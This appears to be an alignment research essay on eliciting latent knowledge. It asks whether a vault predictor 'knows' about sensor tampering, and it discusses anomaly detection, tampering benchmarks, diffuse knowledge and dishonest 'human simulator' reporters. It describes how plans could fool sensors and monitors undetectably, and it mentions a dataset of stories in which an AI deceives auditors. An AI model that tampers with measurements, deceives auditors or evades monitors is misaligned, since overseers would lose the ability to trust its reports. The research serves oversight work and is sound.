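A trace may also appear later. In another of their examples, the robber puts up a fake screen that rips after the theft. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the screen will rip during the forecast period and expose the pedestal. The best forecast after a theft is then 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 94.1%, and removing only the theft adds about 0.047 bits of loss. This gives the predictor a small reason to keep track of the diamond behind the screen.

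This case also shows a fault in the single-case criterion. The 94.1% forecast has an expected loss of 0.323 bits in the real world, but it would have had an expected loss of 0.128 bits if the diamond had been there. Judged by raw loss, a perfectly calibrated forecast of a theft looks like a mistaken belief that nothing happened, because a vault without a theft is easier to predict. Subtracting the loss that no forecaster could avoid from each figure corrects this, leaving zero in the real world and 0.047 bits in the world where the diamond is still there.

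### Use on this input and use in general

The best argument that the predictor has this knowledge relies on how it makes forecasts on nights when the camera is working. Suppose it has an internal variable for the diamond's location. Reversing this variable on those nights makes its forecasts 6.5 bits worse. If someone tampers with the camera in 10% of cases, reversing the variable every time makes forecasts 5.85 bits worse on average, so the predictor clearly uses it. We can still read the value "gone" as a belief that the diamond is gone, even on a night when the camera would show a diamond anyway.

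People can know things when nothing depends on them, as a doctor knows her own blood group on days when she doesn't need it. A theoretical reason to fix a variable's meaning by its general use is that a state can misrepresent the diamond's location only if it already means something about the location, independently of tonight's case. Shea's account allows for this by tying content to success over a range of inputs. On this reading, the causal criterion settles what the variable is about, and the predictor knows about the theft if the variable also has the right value tonight.

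The difficulty is that training gives the predictor no reason to get the value right tonight. We can compare three predictors:

- One works out the diamond's location on every input.
- Another checks for camera tampering first. If it finds any, it forecasts a diamond and leaves the location variable at its default value, "in the vault".
- A third has no location variable, only a variable for whether the camera will show a diamond, which is on if the diamond is there or someone has tampered.

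All three make the same forecasts and have the same loss. If computing time is scarce, the predictor that always finds the location is at a disadvantage, because after tampering it does work that can't improve the forecast. Christiano and colleagues similarly remark that a predictor has no reason to compute anything more once it has the video. They also worry about a reporter that stops as soon as it can show that either the diamond is in the room or a human will believe that it is. A predictor could take the same shortcut. In the case of the cautious robber, the picture is settled before anyone decides whether to steal the diamond, so the predictor never has to work out whether it is stolen.

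General use therefore gives the location variable a meaning but doesn't ensure that it is correct. In the predictor that skips the work of updating it, the variable is still set to "in the vault" after a flawless theft. By the standard that was meant to show that this predictor has knowledge, it has a false belief about the location, even though its forecast is excellent.

The tracking view has the same problem. Suppose the variable is wrong about flawless thefts, which make up 1% of cases, and right about everything else. It is then 99% reliable, but wrong whenever the owner most needs it. A tracking theorist has to ask how reliable the variable is on plans like tonight's, which can't be determined from the predictor's overall record.

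Some predictors would model the theft anyway. In Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Paul Christiano imagines a robber who swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. A predictor that simulated the vault atom by atom would have to simulate the swap to reach the next frame. A much simpler predictor might represent the diamond as a basic object that stays where it is, and so predict the next frame correctly without representing the swap. A screen in front of a camera could show almost anything, so Christiano and colleagues argue elsewhere that a false picture looks normal only because somebody worked to make it so. A predictor that predicts a detailed and convincing forgery probably has to model some of that work. But this argument supports knowledge of the forgery rather than of the theft, since a forger can finish the picture before the diamond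 has moved.

On the user view, the missing fact matters greatly to the owner, who would reject the plan on learning of the theft, even though the fact would not improve the forecast. Counting the search procedure as a user doesn't make the vault as a whole aware of the theft, because the search chooses plans by ratings of the forecast video, and those ratings are the same whether or not the diamond is there.

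### A predictor that models only the recordings

Some predictors may have no variable for the diamond or anything else in the vault. A network trained only on video files, for example, could end up as a large set of rules about which frames follow which. One might say that such a predictor knows everything there is to know from its point of view, because its forecasts of its observations are true.

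Demski criticises the idea of truth behind this, which is that a hypothesis is true if it predicts observations correctly. Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that weighs every computer program that could have produced the data, suggests this idea. Demski accepts correct prediction as a way to choose between hypotheses, but finds it solipsistic as an account of truth because it leaves no room for statements about other people or external objects to be true. It also leaves each agent with a private language for its own observations, and even agents with identical cameras would not share a language if the cameras pointed at different things.

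Supporters of the accuracy view can use the loss to decide which facts a predictor knows and still accept that the diamond's location is a fact about the vault. They don't have to equate truth with correct observation, which would mean that a correct prediction of a flawlessly forged video left out no facts. But if a predictor consists only of rules about frames, they have very little basis for deciding what it knows about the vault, because no part of it represents the vault.

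Translating such a predictor by matching behaviour can fail to reveal tampering. *Ontological crises in artificial agents' value systems* made an early proposal for relating two models of the world by pairing states that behave alike. Christiano and colleagues object that if tampering makes one state of the world look to people exactly like another, this method pairs the tampered state with the one it imitates.

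It is not even clear what the predictor observes. Training compares its forecast with a file, which may not show what happened to the diamond. The camera may be pointing at a moving picture, its light detectors may fail, or the data may not come from the camera at all. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano raises the possibility that a "sensor reading" is whatever ends up in a dataset in a datacentre. Anyone who took over the datacentre could then erase what the sensors had recorded, and a predictor of the file would treat that edit as one more thing that affects the data.

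When the vault has many sensors, there is some reason to expect a predictor to learn more than rules about frames. Suppose the diamond is present 90% of the time, and each sensor indicates a diamond with probability 0.99 if it is there and 0.01 if it isn't. A predictor that forecasts two sensors separately has an average log loss of about 0.99 bits per pair of readings, while one that accounts for their correlation has a loss of about 0.62. With ten sensors, a table of every combination needs 1,023 probabilities. A model with a single variable for the diamond needs 21, one for how often the diamond is there and two for each sensor. A predictor with limited capacity would therefore benefit from learning that variable.

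That variable explains why the sensors agree, and in training they agree because of the diamond. Someone who tampers with all ten sensors can make them agree that a diamond is present when it is not. The variable then has the value "present" and the forecast is correct, but the predictor's model of the world does not distinguish a real diamond from consistent sensor readings of one.

### Two reasons for the same forecast

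Christiano compares this situation to a test for prime numbers. The Fermat test takes a whole number *n* and a random smaller number *a*, raises *a* to the power *n*, and divides the result by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, the number passes:

*n* passes if *aⁿ* mod *n* = *a*

With *a* = 2, the number 7 passes because 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The number 15 fails because 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15. Every prime passes for every *a*, but so do a few numbers that are not prime, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560, one less than 561.

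The coincidence is rare among ordinary numbers. There are 1,229 primes below 10,000 and only seven Carmichael numbers, so a number in this range that passes for every *a* is prime more than 99% of the time. But if we search the same range for a number above 3 that passes for every *a* and is also divisible by 3, no prime qualifies, and the search returns 561.

In Christiano's analogy, primes correspond to situations that really are good, Carmichael numbers to sensor tampering, and passing the test to a good-looking forecast. A search for plans with perfect forecasts adds further conditions. If tampering meets them more often than real success does, the search will find tampering. The predictor might contain nothing that distinguishes tampering from real success. Christiano writes that such a predictor would in some sense not know whether someone had tampered with the sensors, and could not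 answer honestly "even if it wanted to". He finds this possibility extremely weird but has not ruled it out.

The accuracy view leads to the same conclusion. Replacing 561 with an ordinary composite number would usually change the test's result, but replacing it with a prime would not. The result depends only on whether the number is either prime or Carmichael, not on which of the two it is. Similarly, a predictor of this kind knows that either the diamond is safe or someone has tampered with the sensors. On the tracking view, passing the test is a reliable sign of primality among ordinary numbers but a worthless one in our search for multiples of 3.

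Yet the test may compute more than its result shows. One common way to raise 2 to the power 561 is by repeated squaring, which passes through these steps:

2¹⁴⁰ mod 561 = 67

2²⁸⁰ mod 561 = 67² mod 561 = 1

If 561 were prime, only 1 and 560 could give 1 when squared, so the 67 proves that it is not prime. The Fermat test calculates this number but does not use it. A stronger procedure, the Rabin–Miller test, checks for this kind of evidence. Anyone who understood the 67 could tell from the Fermat test's working that 561 is not prime, but people who had only that test would see no reason to look at the number. Christiano points out that people were in that position until the 1970s, and that there is no obvious automatic way to turn the Fermat test into a stronger one.

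The primality test therefore leaves two possibilities. The predictor may contain an unused clue like the 67, which a reporter could learn to read. Or there may be no efficient way to tell the mechanisms apart. In that case, neither a better loss function for the reporter nor interpretability (the study of how networks compute their outputs) would help, because there would be no efficient method to find.

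How we define knowledge affects whether this case counts as a failure to elicit latent knowledge, because a predictor defined as having no knowledge has nothing to elicit. Christiano warns against taking comfort in such a definition, since the vault would still carry out an ingenious plan that lost the diamond. He thinks it unwise to classify such outcomes using a word as vague as "knowledge".

When he wrote, he had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient method could tell apart. Even the primality case has good tests. Still, he gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetectable tampering. A claim about every possible circuit is very bold, and nobody had defined "distinct mechanism" precisely enough for others to look for counterexamples.

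The analogy may also exaggerate the danger. Being prime has little internal structure, and Christiano suggests that it may be more like a raw fact than the presence of a person or a diamond is. A predictor with a detailed mechanical understanding of a room might be unable to confuse the room with a picture of it. The knowledge might also lie in whatever proposes the plans. If the sensors were so robust that random actions never defeated them, a system that kept proposing successful tampering would have to be aiming at it in some way, and one might detect that aim even if the predictor could not separate the outcomes. Christiano considers this challenging too, since a proposer might also find successful plans without distinguishing the mechanisms.

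### Checking for the usual reason

We could ask whether the predictor's forecast came about in the usual way, instead of asking whether the predictor knows about the tampering. This is the idea behind mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano describes in an Alignment Research Center post. We first collect cases in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe, and explain how the predictor's computation produces the forecast in those cases. Then we check whether the same explanation applies to the forecast for a new plan.

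The picture of the diamond normally stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If the robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and made something that looks like it. We can notice this change in explanation without a variable labelled "tampering", so this method could work where the accuracy view finds no knowledge of the theft. But the two explanations must differ somewhere in the predictor's computation. They would not differ in the simple predictor that assumes the diamond never moves, which would go through its usual steps during the swap.

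Christiano also allows for a little tampering in the training cases. Let ε be a number slightly larger than the combined probability of the bad reasons. A set of reasons is plausibly good if it accounts for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the training cases in which the diamond appears safe. For a new plan, we look for a plausibly good set that fails to explain the forecast. If we find one, we treat the plan as suspect.

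Suppose that among the cases where the diamond appears safe, nobody comes for it in 90%, a guard stops the robber in 9%, the vault carries out a clever defence in 0.95%, and tampering makes it appear safe in 0.05%. With ε at 0.1%, we can leave out tampering and still explain 99.95% of the cases, so a new plan that depends on tampering is suspect. We can't leave out the clever defence, because the other explanations cover only 99.05% of the cases, so a plan that depends on it is allowed. If we set ε at 1%, we can leave out either, and the method rejects the clever defence along with the tampering.

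This is a serious limitation, because the owner wants an AI that can think of new defences. If the training data covered only quiet nights, the normal reasons would include no robberies, and even an honest defence would look abnormal. Christiano's suggested remedy uses a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. On a quiet night, or after a clever defence, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is there. After tampering, they agree because someone has interfered with both. The method would therefore be to look for the earliest point where the causes of the two readings meet. A new defence affects both readings by keeping the diamond safe, while tampering affects them by some other route.

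All this depends on a usable definition of an explanation, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was still working on. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, directly from its weights. This is more efficient than running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. But estimating an average is still far from explaining why a predictor expects one particular picture of a diamond.

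### Experiments on measurement tampering

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built an experimental version of the vault example. Each case in their data has a text, several yes-or-no measurements of whether something happened, and a hidden label for whether it really did. They started with language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters that predict the measurements, and tried to make them detect whether the event really happened without using the hidden labels. They wrote or generated the tampering themselves instead of training an AI to do it.

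In the diamond dataset, the text is a short computer program. A list called the vault starts with a diamond object in it, and a protector and a robber take turns making changes. Three measurements check the shine of the brightest object, the hardness of the hardest one, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. In one example, the robber removes the diamond, but all three measurements are still positive because a hard rock remains and the protector has rewritten the vault's functions so that it reports the right shine and prints the right word.

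Roger and colleagues call such a case a fake positive, as opposed to a real positive, in which the diamond is still there. Their 5,000 trusted training examples use only 29 simple kinds of action, which never falsify all the measurements. A further 20,000 untrusted examples add 76 harder kinds. Of these examples, 10% are fake positives, but they are not labeled as such. The detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

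The other datasets have the same structure. One contains stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI that has to reach a profit target and sometimes deceives the auditors. In another, the task is to tell whether a text meets a condition that triggers certain changes to it, when other conditions can trigger similar changes. The last contains computer functions that pass their tests but may still be wrong. The table gives the models' scores for predicting the measurements, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

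| Dataset | Predicting single measurements | Predicting whether all are positive | Detecting fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.97 | 0.93 | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | 0.92 | 0.91 | Best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | 0.84 | 0.75 | Best method beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
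| Function correctness | 0.77 | 0.80 | Simple baselines did better than most of the newer methods |

The ceiling is the score of a model trained on the hidden labels. On the stories, that score was almost perfect, and no detector came near it. Some probes trained on the trusted stories did worse than guessing on the untrusted ones, so what they had learned tended to give the wrong answer there. On the diamonds, Roger and colleagues describe the four successful methods as close to the ceiling in one place and not close in another, so it is unclear how much room for improvement was left.

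One of the more successful methods that Roger and colleagues tested uses failed tampering. If the shine and the hardness suggest a diamond but the printed contents do not, something like tampering has probably happened. They trained a probe to separate these inconsistent cases from the trusted ones, then applied it to cases in which all the measurements agreed. When this works, the predictor's activations have something in common across failed and successful tampering. That is evidence for the defence based on general use, because a feature that helps to predict failed tampering can remain active when the tampering succeeds. The text and function datasets contain no failed tampering that leaves strong evidence behind, and Roger and colleagues think this makes those datasets considerably less realistic.

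The scores don't show whether a predictor knows that the diamond is gone or only that someone has interfered with the measurements. In the diamond dataset, Roger and colleagues removed cases from the validation set if the diamond was safe but a measurement would have been positive even without it. In the remaining positive cases, theft and successful tampering go together, so a detector of either one can get a high score. They did this deliberately, because either kind of detector would remove the incentive to tamper, but it means we can't use the results to choose between the two verdicts in the theft-and-tampering example. The ceiling also doesn't show that the original predictor had worked out the hidden fact, because the model could have learned to do so from training on the labels.

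Researchers have since tested anomaly detection on language models that EleutherAI, a research group, trained to answer accurately when the prompt began with "Alice" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob" (EleutherAI, *mad research update*). *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, published in 2025, reports tests of many detectors on such models. Some detectors separated normal from abnormal cases very well on certain tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. These experiments involve no sensor tampering, so they are more relevant to Christiano's method than to whether the predictor knows about tampering.

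In a more recent experiment, *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered the answers of 19 language models while the models were still writing them, and measured how surprising the text that followed was to each model. Surprise rose in all 19, but almost none of the models reported that anyone had changed their words. Some produced confused text, and others corrected the answer without comment. Models that mentioned the oddity attributed it to a typing error, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. Larger models were not clearly better at noticing.

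Higher surprise shows that the alteration affected the models' predictions. It does not show that the models knew about the tampering but could not report it, because a change in the text can make the next words hard to predict whether a typing error or an experimenter caused it. To show that a model had identified tampering, we would need to find an internal state that responds differently to a deliberate change and to an accidental one that produces the same text.

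## Whether knowledge used in prediction can be too diffuse to report

In the shadow example, the predictor had one feature for tampering, and an investigator could reverse it and watch the forecast change. A real network's forecasts could depend on the tampering even though no single identifiable variable inside the network holds that information. Such knowledge is diffuse, and a reporter might find nothing definite to read.

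Whether that is a serious problem depends on what "diffuse" means. It can mean at least four things:

- Many internal features each carry a little of the information.
- Many separate rules each deal with a few inputs.
- The system acts on the information by following a procedure but does not state it anywhere.
- The information is there, but extracting it takes a lot of work.

### Counting votes

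Suppose the predictor has 101 rules for judging whether a plan will tamper with the camera. Each rule applies to a different part of the action sequence and gives a yes or no, and the forecast is the majority answer. For simplicity, assume that tampering occurs in half of all cases and that each rule is right 55% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then right about 84% of the time.

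An investigator now deletes one rule and lets a coin settle any ties. The missing vote matters only when the other hundred rules split evenly, which happens 4.8% of the time. In those cases the rule would have been right 55% of the time and the coin is right 50% of the time, so the deletion costs

0.048 × (0.55 − 0.50) ≈ 0.0024

or 0.24 percentage points. Even if the investigator compares the predictor before and after on the same inputs, it takes roughly 17,000 cases for a drop of that size to reach two standard errors. Someone who tried each rule on a thousand cases would probably conclude that none of them mattered. Yet deleting fifty rules at once brings the accuracy down to 76%, and reversing all 101 makes the majority wrong 84% of the time.

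This is more a warning about method than an obstacle to reporting, because a reporter can count the votes and even give a probability. Each vote for tampering multiplies the odds of tampering by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each vote against divides them by the same amount. A count of 60 to 41 gives odds of about 45 to 1, a probability of 98%, while a count of 51 to 50 gives only 55%. The predictor doesn't need to store the total anywhere. On the accuracy view, we can treat the count itself as the feature that the causal criterion requires, since the criterion doesn't limit a feature to one unit of the network.

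Rules that each cover only a few inputs are a more awkward case. A system might have a thousand rules, each of which applies to 0.1% of action sequences and predicts those correctly. Replacing one rule with guessing lowers average accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, which is less than the drop from removing one of the voters. But accuracy on the sequences that the rule covered falls by 50 points. The single-case criterion works well here because one rule produces the forecast for any particular plan.

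A reporter has more trouble. If all thousand rules switch on the same later feature, the reporter can read that feature. If each rule adjusts the forecast separately, the reporter needs a thousand translations. People can supply correct answers only for plans they understand, and if those plans involve only 600 of the rules, training gives the reporter no information about what the other 400 mean. The voting rules don't cause this problem, because all 101 vote on every labelled plan. Experiments suggest that some trained networks do rely on many separate rules.

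### The chess program and its queen

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board, but the rival program contained no explicit rule to that effect. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, quotes the story and works out several ways a system could have information without representing it.

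A program can carry information in the order in which it does things. A program that diagnoses faults in circuits might check the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. When it reaches the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is fine, although it has not stored this anywhere. Similarly, a chess program might bring its queen out early because of the order in which it considers its pieces. It might start with the least valuable pieces and go on to the next whenever it finds no move that scores well enough. If the scoring rewards aggression, few opening moves will score well, and the program will reach the queen too soon.

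Information can also lie partly in the surroundings. Directions such as "two lefts and a right" will take someone to Cummins's house without mentioning where he lives. Someone with directions to his house and to Paul's would have to follow both, on the ground or on a good map, to tell whether the two men live in the same place. In chess, a program with poor tactics for controlling the centre might have to bring out its queen early to protect its knights whenever it played a good opponent. Cummins remarks that bringing the queen out early would then be the opponent's goal.

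A predictor could have information about the vault in either of these ways. It might run its routine for forged pictures only after finding signs of tampering, in which case a reporter could check whether the routine runs. Or it might copy the pedestal from each frame to the next, which works because diamonds usually stay where they are. Nobody could learn that fact about diamonds from the copying rule alone, so a reporter would need some knowledge of the world as well as access to the predictor.

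In Dennett's story, however, somebody did report the implicit information in one short sentence, which a sceptic could check by counting how often the queen came out in the first ten moves. The story is also about a general policy, whereas the vault's owner asks about a particular fact. A predictor could have a definite internal state for whether tonight's plan will tamper, even if the principle that tampering freezes shadows exists only in its procedures.

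Cummins would not call the implicit information knowledge. He argues that even a program with an explicit instruction to deploy the queen early merely executes that instruction, much as a rubber band executes the rule "if pulled, then stretch". On his view, a representation counts as knowledge or belief only if it exists in the system while it runs, is available as a premise in reasoning, and is open to assessment against evidence. He accepts that experts can therefore lose knowledge as a skill becomes automatic, if the rules turn into instructions.

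Longer training could have that effect on a predictor by replacing a slow inference about tampering with a quick routine that gives the same forecast. The predictor might then know less than before by Cummins's standard, but it would know as much on the accuracy view, because its forecast would depend just as heavily on the tampering. The accuracy view suits the vault better, since the search can exploit a successful forecast of tampering whether or not the predictor reasons its way to it.

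### A fact that no single bit reveals

The vote was easy to read because each rule carried a little information about the tampering. But the individual parts can also carry none. Suppose the predictor contains *k* bits, each on or off at random, and the plan tampers exactly when an odd number of them are on. Whether a number is odd or even is called its parity. Knowing any *k* − 1 of the bits leaves the chance of tampering at 50%, because the last bit is equally likely to make the total odd or even.

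A linear probe fails here when *k* is at least 2, because its log loss is lowest when it gives every bit a weight of zero and answers 50% every time. Interfering with the predictor reveals more, because reversing any single bit reverses the answer. By contrast, a linear probe could read the votes perfectly, but reversing one of them hardly ever changed anything. An investigator who uses only one of these methods will therefore miss some kinds of diffuse knowledge.

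Christiano and colleagues give a similar example of what a direct translator might have to do. It could look for the diamond by checking whether two nodes of the predictor's Bayes net, the 38th and the 187th, have the same value. If each node is on half the time, independently of the other, neither one alone gives any information about the diamond.

Running such a translator takes little computation, since it only has to count the bits that are on. Finding it can be much harder. If 10 relevant bits are hidden among 1,000, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten. Perfect labels make it unnecessary to search through these sets, because each labelled case gives an equation, and solving a little over a thousand equations identifies the right bits. When some labels are wrong, as people's judgments about tampering might well be, nobody knows a fast method that works in general.

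The chess remark, the vote and the parity bits all allow a short report, so knowledge can be diffuse and still reportable. The resources needed for translation can prevent a report, and these include what it takes to find a translator as well as to store and run it.

People also have information that they can use for one task but not another. In *Fragmentation and Information Access*, Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Many readers can't answer, although they know the word "dreamt" and can spell it. Elga and Rayo suggest describing a mind by an access table, which lists what information is available for each purpose. A table for the predictor might show information about the tampering as available for forecasting shadows but not for answering questions. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes this approach, which divides beliefs into separate states,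 from one based on how a thinker processes representations. The parity example fits the processing approach more naturally, because all the bits are in one place and the reader only has to do the right calculation.

### What a limited reader can extract

Usable information, the measure that Xu and colleagues proposed, makes part of this cost precise. We describe a reader by the set *V* of prediction methods that it may use. Let *X* be what the reader sees, such as the predictor's activations, and let *f* be one of the methods in *V*. The uncertainty that remains after reading is

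H_V(*Z* | *X*) = the lowest average of −log₂ *f*(*Z* | *X*) for any *f* in *V*

and the usable information is the reduction in uncertainty:

I_V(*X* → *Z*) = H_V(*Z*) − H_V(*Z* | *X*)

where H_V(*Z*) is the lowest average loss that the reader can achieve without seeing *X*. If *V* contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. In both of our examples tampering occurs half the time, so a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty.

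| Reader | 101 votes | Parity of *k* bits (*k* ≥ 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sees one feature | 0.007 bits | 0 bits |
| Sees all features, linear methods only | 0.49 bits | 0 bits |
| Sees all features, any method | 0.49 bits | 1 bit |

The linear reader can extract all the information in the votes but none of the information in the parity bits. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can hold a lot of information even if a given reader can extract little of it.

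Computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, which in principle determine an opponent's plans but are of no use to a reader without the computing power to decrypt them. Decryption greatly increases the usable information without changing the mutual information. The predictor does something similar when it works out the tampering from a list of commands. Conditional mutual information cannot capture this, but a conditional form of usable information can, because it measures what a limited reader gains from the activations beyond what it could get from the commands alone.

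*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also describes a version for single cases, which compares the probability the reader gives the true answer with and without the activations. Suppose the usual rate of tampering is 10% and tonight's plan does tamper. If the activations raise the reader's probability of tampering to 90%, they provide log₂(0.9/0.1), or about 3.2 bits. If they lower it to 1%, the figure is about −3.3 bits, and the reader would have done better without them. The average can therefore be positive even when the reader is badly wrong about a particular plan.

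The measure scores the best method in *V*, even if nobody could find it. If *V* includes every parity of ten bits out of a thousand, the tampering counts as one bit of usable information, even when the labels are too unreliable for anybody to identify the ten bits. Xu and colleagues prove that an investigator can estimate usable information from a limited number of samples if *V* is not too rich, but their result does not cover how long it takes to find a method.

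### When the translator outgrows the simulator

The direct translator, which reports honestly, seems simpler than the human simulator. It needs only a definition, in the predictor's terms, of each human concept that comes up, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising complicated reporters during training. They also consider training a separate reporter for a single question, so that the translator would need to define fewer concepts.

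They then explain that the plan could fail because the translator may have to grow with the predictor, while the size of the human simulator depends on the human model. They imagine a predictor that models the world in low-level physics and a translator that has to work out how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the room as rigid bodies, this may be fairly simple. With each further step down, to molecules, atoms and then fields, the translator has to do more to identify a person from the predictor's variables. They admit that this example is unrealistic and that the steps could not continue forever, but they think other mismatches could have the same effect.

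For instance, suppose the simulator always needs a billion parameters and the translator needs one for every thousand in the predictor. If the predictor has 100 billion parameters, the translator needs 100 million and is ten times smaller than the simulator. If the predictor has 10 trillion, the translator needs 10 billion and is ten times larger. The translator would still be practical, since it would add only 0.1% to the size of the whole system, but training that preferred the smaller reporter would now select the dishonest simulator over the honest translator.

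A penalty on computing time does somewhat better. The simulator has to work through the human model for every question, while the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. In a network with 10¹³ nodes, just looking at the relevant ones could take a long time, but the time saved by reuse might grow with the network. This helps only if the training questions require hard inference. If people's own reasoning about the training cases is easy to imitate, the simulator's computing time stays constant as the predictor grows, and with a large enough predictor the simulator is again faster than the translator. Extremely hard questions may not help either, because both reporters could fail on a problem that depended on breaking a code. Christiano and colleagues consider this approach more promising than their earlier ones and leave open whether a clever choice of training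 questions could make it work.

All of this assumes that the translator has clear concepts to work with. Christiano and colleagues worry most about what they call "messy" mismatches, where the predictor divides up the world in a way that is neither more detailed nor more abstract than ours. The predictor might mix rules for thinking with beliefs about particular things, or reason directly about a tangle of correlations. The researchers point to large language models, which contain some structures people recognise and many they do not. They also cannot say exactly what a translation should do in general, or why one should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor and the human both predict well because each of their models somehow corresponds to reality, and that a translator should go from one model to reality and from there to the other.

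Messiness also makes a translation harder to trust. In the hardest cases, they write, the translation is more complicated than the original predictor. A reporter that complicated could infer the answer itself, or invent the structure the investigators hoped to find. A correct report would then show that the reporter knew about the tampering, but not necessarily that the predictor did.

### Demski's three levels

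Demski responds to the problem of computational demands by asking which definition of knowledge would keep them under control. He distinguishes three versions of the problem by how much computation they require.

The most demanding version counts anything that correlates with the predictor's activity as part of its knowledge. If the predictor has represented how a row of dominoes is set up, the reporter has to work out how they will fall, even if the predictor never did. This is safe, because a reporter can do no harm by knowing too much, but it could require unlimited computation.

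In the middle version, a system knows something if a computationally close version of it could report it. Demski compares a book that explains a very fast sorting algorithm with an encrypted copy of the same book. Someone who owns the readable book can look up the algorithm and use it, and so knows how to sort that fast in a practical sense. Someone who owns only the encrypted copy does not. His provisional definition concerns a program that reads the complete record of the predictor's computation. The program first gives a yes or no on whether it can decide the fact in this case, and if it can, it then gives the answer. The predictor has "L-knowledge" of the fact in a given case if the program says that it can decide and

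*K* + log *T* < *L*

where *K* is the program's length, *T* is its running time and *L* is a limit that we choose.

The program has to be able to decline to answer, because otherwise the definition would be far too easy to satisfy. One very short program always answers yes and another always answers no, so one of them is right tonight. Demski notices that a program could still get around this by recognising only tonight's case and declining all others, but it would then have to be long enough to describe that case. His definition also excludes a program that is right 95% of the time when it answers, though he thinks one could relax this.

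Trying every program up to *K* bits long for *T* steps each takes roughly 2^*K* × *T* steps, so the sum *K* + log₂ *T* measures how hard it would be to find the translator by blind search. It is a poor measure of how hard the translator is to run. A translator a million bits long is tiny by the standards of modern networks, but *L* has to be above a million to allow it. That limit also allows a 500-bit program that runs for 2^999,000 steps, and nobody would call what that program extracts accessible. A separate limit on running time would fix the definition.

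Demski also hopes to connect L-knowledge with planning. He imagines a vault that uses an undetectable exploit to launch itself into space with the diamond inside, while every sensor reading stays normal. Such a plan relies on facts that people don't know. He conjectures that whenever a system's plans importantly rely on a fact, the system has L-knowledge of that fact for some fairly low *L*. If the conjecture is true, a translator with a fairly low *L* exists in the most worrying cases. He does not prove the conjecture, and even such a translator could be very hard to find.

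The least demanding version requires the predictor to know what it knows. Demski imagines someone who believes that water consists of tiny demons but whose predictions all match ordinary chemistry. A slightly different version of this person could answer chemistry questions correctly, but the person does not know this. If deceiving people requires knowing that one could tell them the truth, a reporter that uncovered only the knowledge the predictor knows it has might be enough to prevent deception. Limiting the reporter in this way might also make the translator easier to find. But Demski has no formal definition of this kind of knowledge, and a pure predictor that forecasts a doctored picture need not be deceiving anyone.

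Someone who worked on the original ELK report replied to Demski that the translator can be arbitrarily complex in absolute terms and still be simple relative to the predictor, for example always a thousandth as complex. The reply offers a reason for hope that depends on the accuracy view, in which knowledge is what the predictor uses to lower its loss. If that view is right, the predictor already has a part that uses the knowledge. A reporter might need no more complexity than that part, plus an amount that depends only on the human model.

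The shadow example supports this. A reporter could let the predictor finish its computation and check whether it gives frozen shadows a 90% or a 10% chance, which would reveal the tampering with almost no extra computation. This method fails when several hidden facts have the same effect on the forecast. If a predictor uses only the fact that either the diamond is safe or someone has forged the picture, it has not computed anything that distinguishes the two, so the amount of computation it used sets no limit on how much a reporter would need to tell them apart.

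### If no affordable reporter exists

Suppose the predictor's forecasts depend on the tampering, but every translator is too large to store, too slow to run or too hard to find. One could say that the predictor does not know about the tampering because nobody could extract that information from it. This fits the user view with a limit on effort, and ordinary usage gives it some support, since we would hesitate to say that the owner of an encrypted book knew what was in it.

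Requiring that knowledge be reportable excludes the hard cases by definition, but the diamond still disappears from the vault. The requirement would also make what the predictor knew depend on the price of computing. A cheaper chip or a new method of finding parities could give an old predictor knowledge without changing its weights or forecasts.

We could instead drop the requirement and say that the predictor knows about the tampering, since its forecasts depend on it. People seem to have this kind of knowledge, which psychologists call implicit knowledge. In Arthur Reber's experiments, people learned to sort strings of letters by a hidden grammar but could not state a rule that explained their answers. If we drop the requirement, though, we might credit predictors with knowledge that nobody could check, and anyone could claim that a messy enough network knew almost anything.

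That objection is partly right. Reber could check what his subjects knew because he had the grammar, and so the correct answers. The swap test gives us a similar advantage with predictors. We can run it without a reporter, and without finding the feature that represents the tampering, as long as we have cases in which we know whether there was tampering, perhaps because the engineers staged it or found the damage afterwards. If the forecasts in those cases are consistently less accurate after a swap, that is evidence that the predictor depends on information about the tampering, or about something that reliably goes with it, however diffusely it holds that information.

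Reportability therefore seems better left out of the definition. The swap test can show whether a predictor's forecasts depend on a fact, and usable information can measure how much of that fact a given reader could extract. A predictor can score high on the first and low on the second. That combination is the one that should worry the vault's owner, and calling it ignorance would make it harder to describe.

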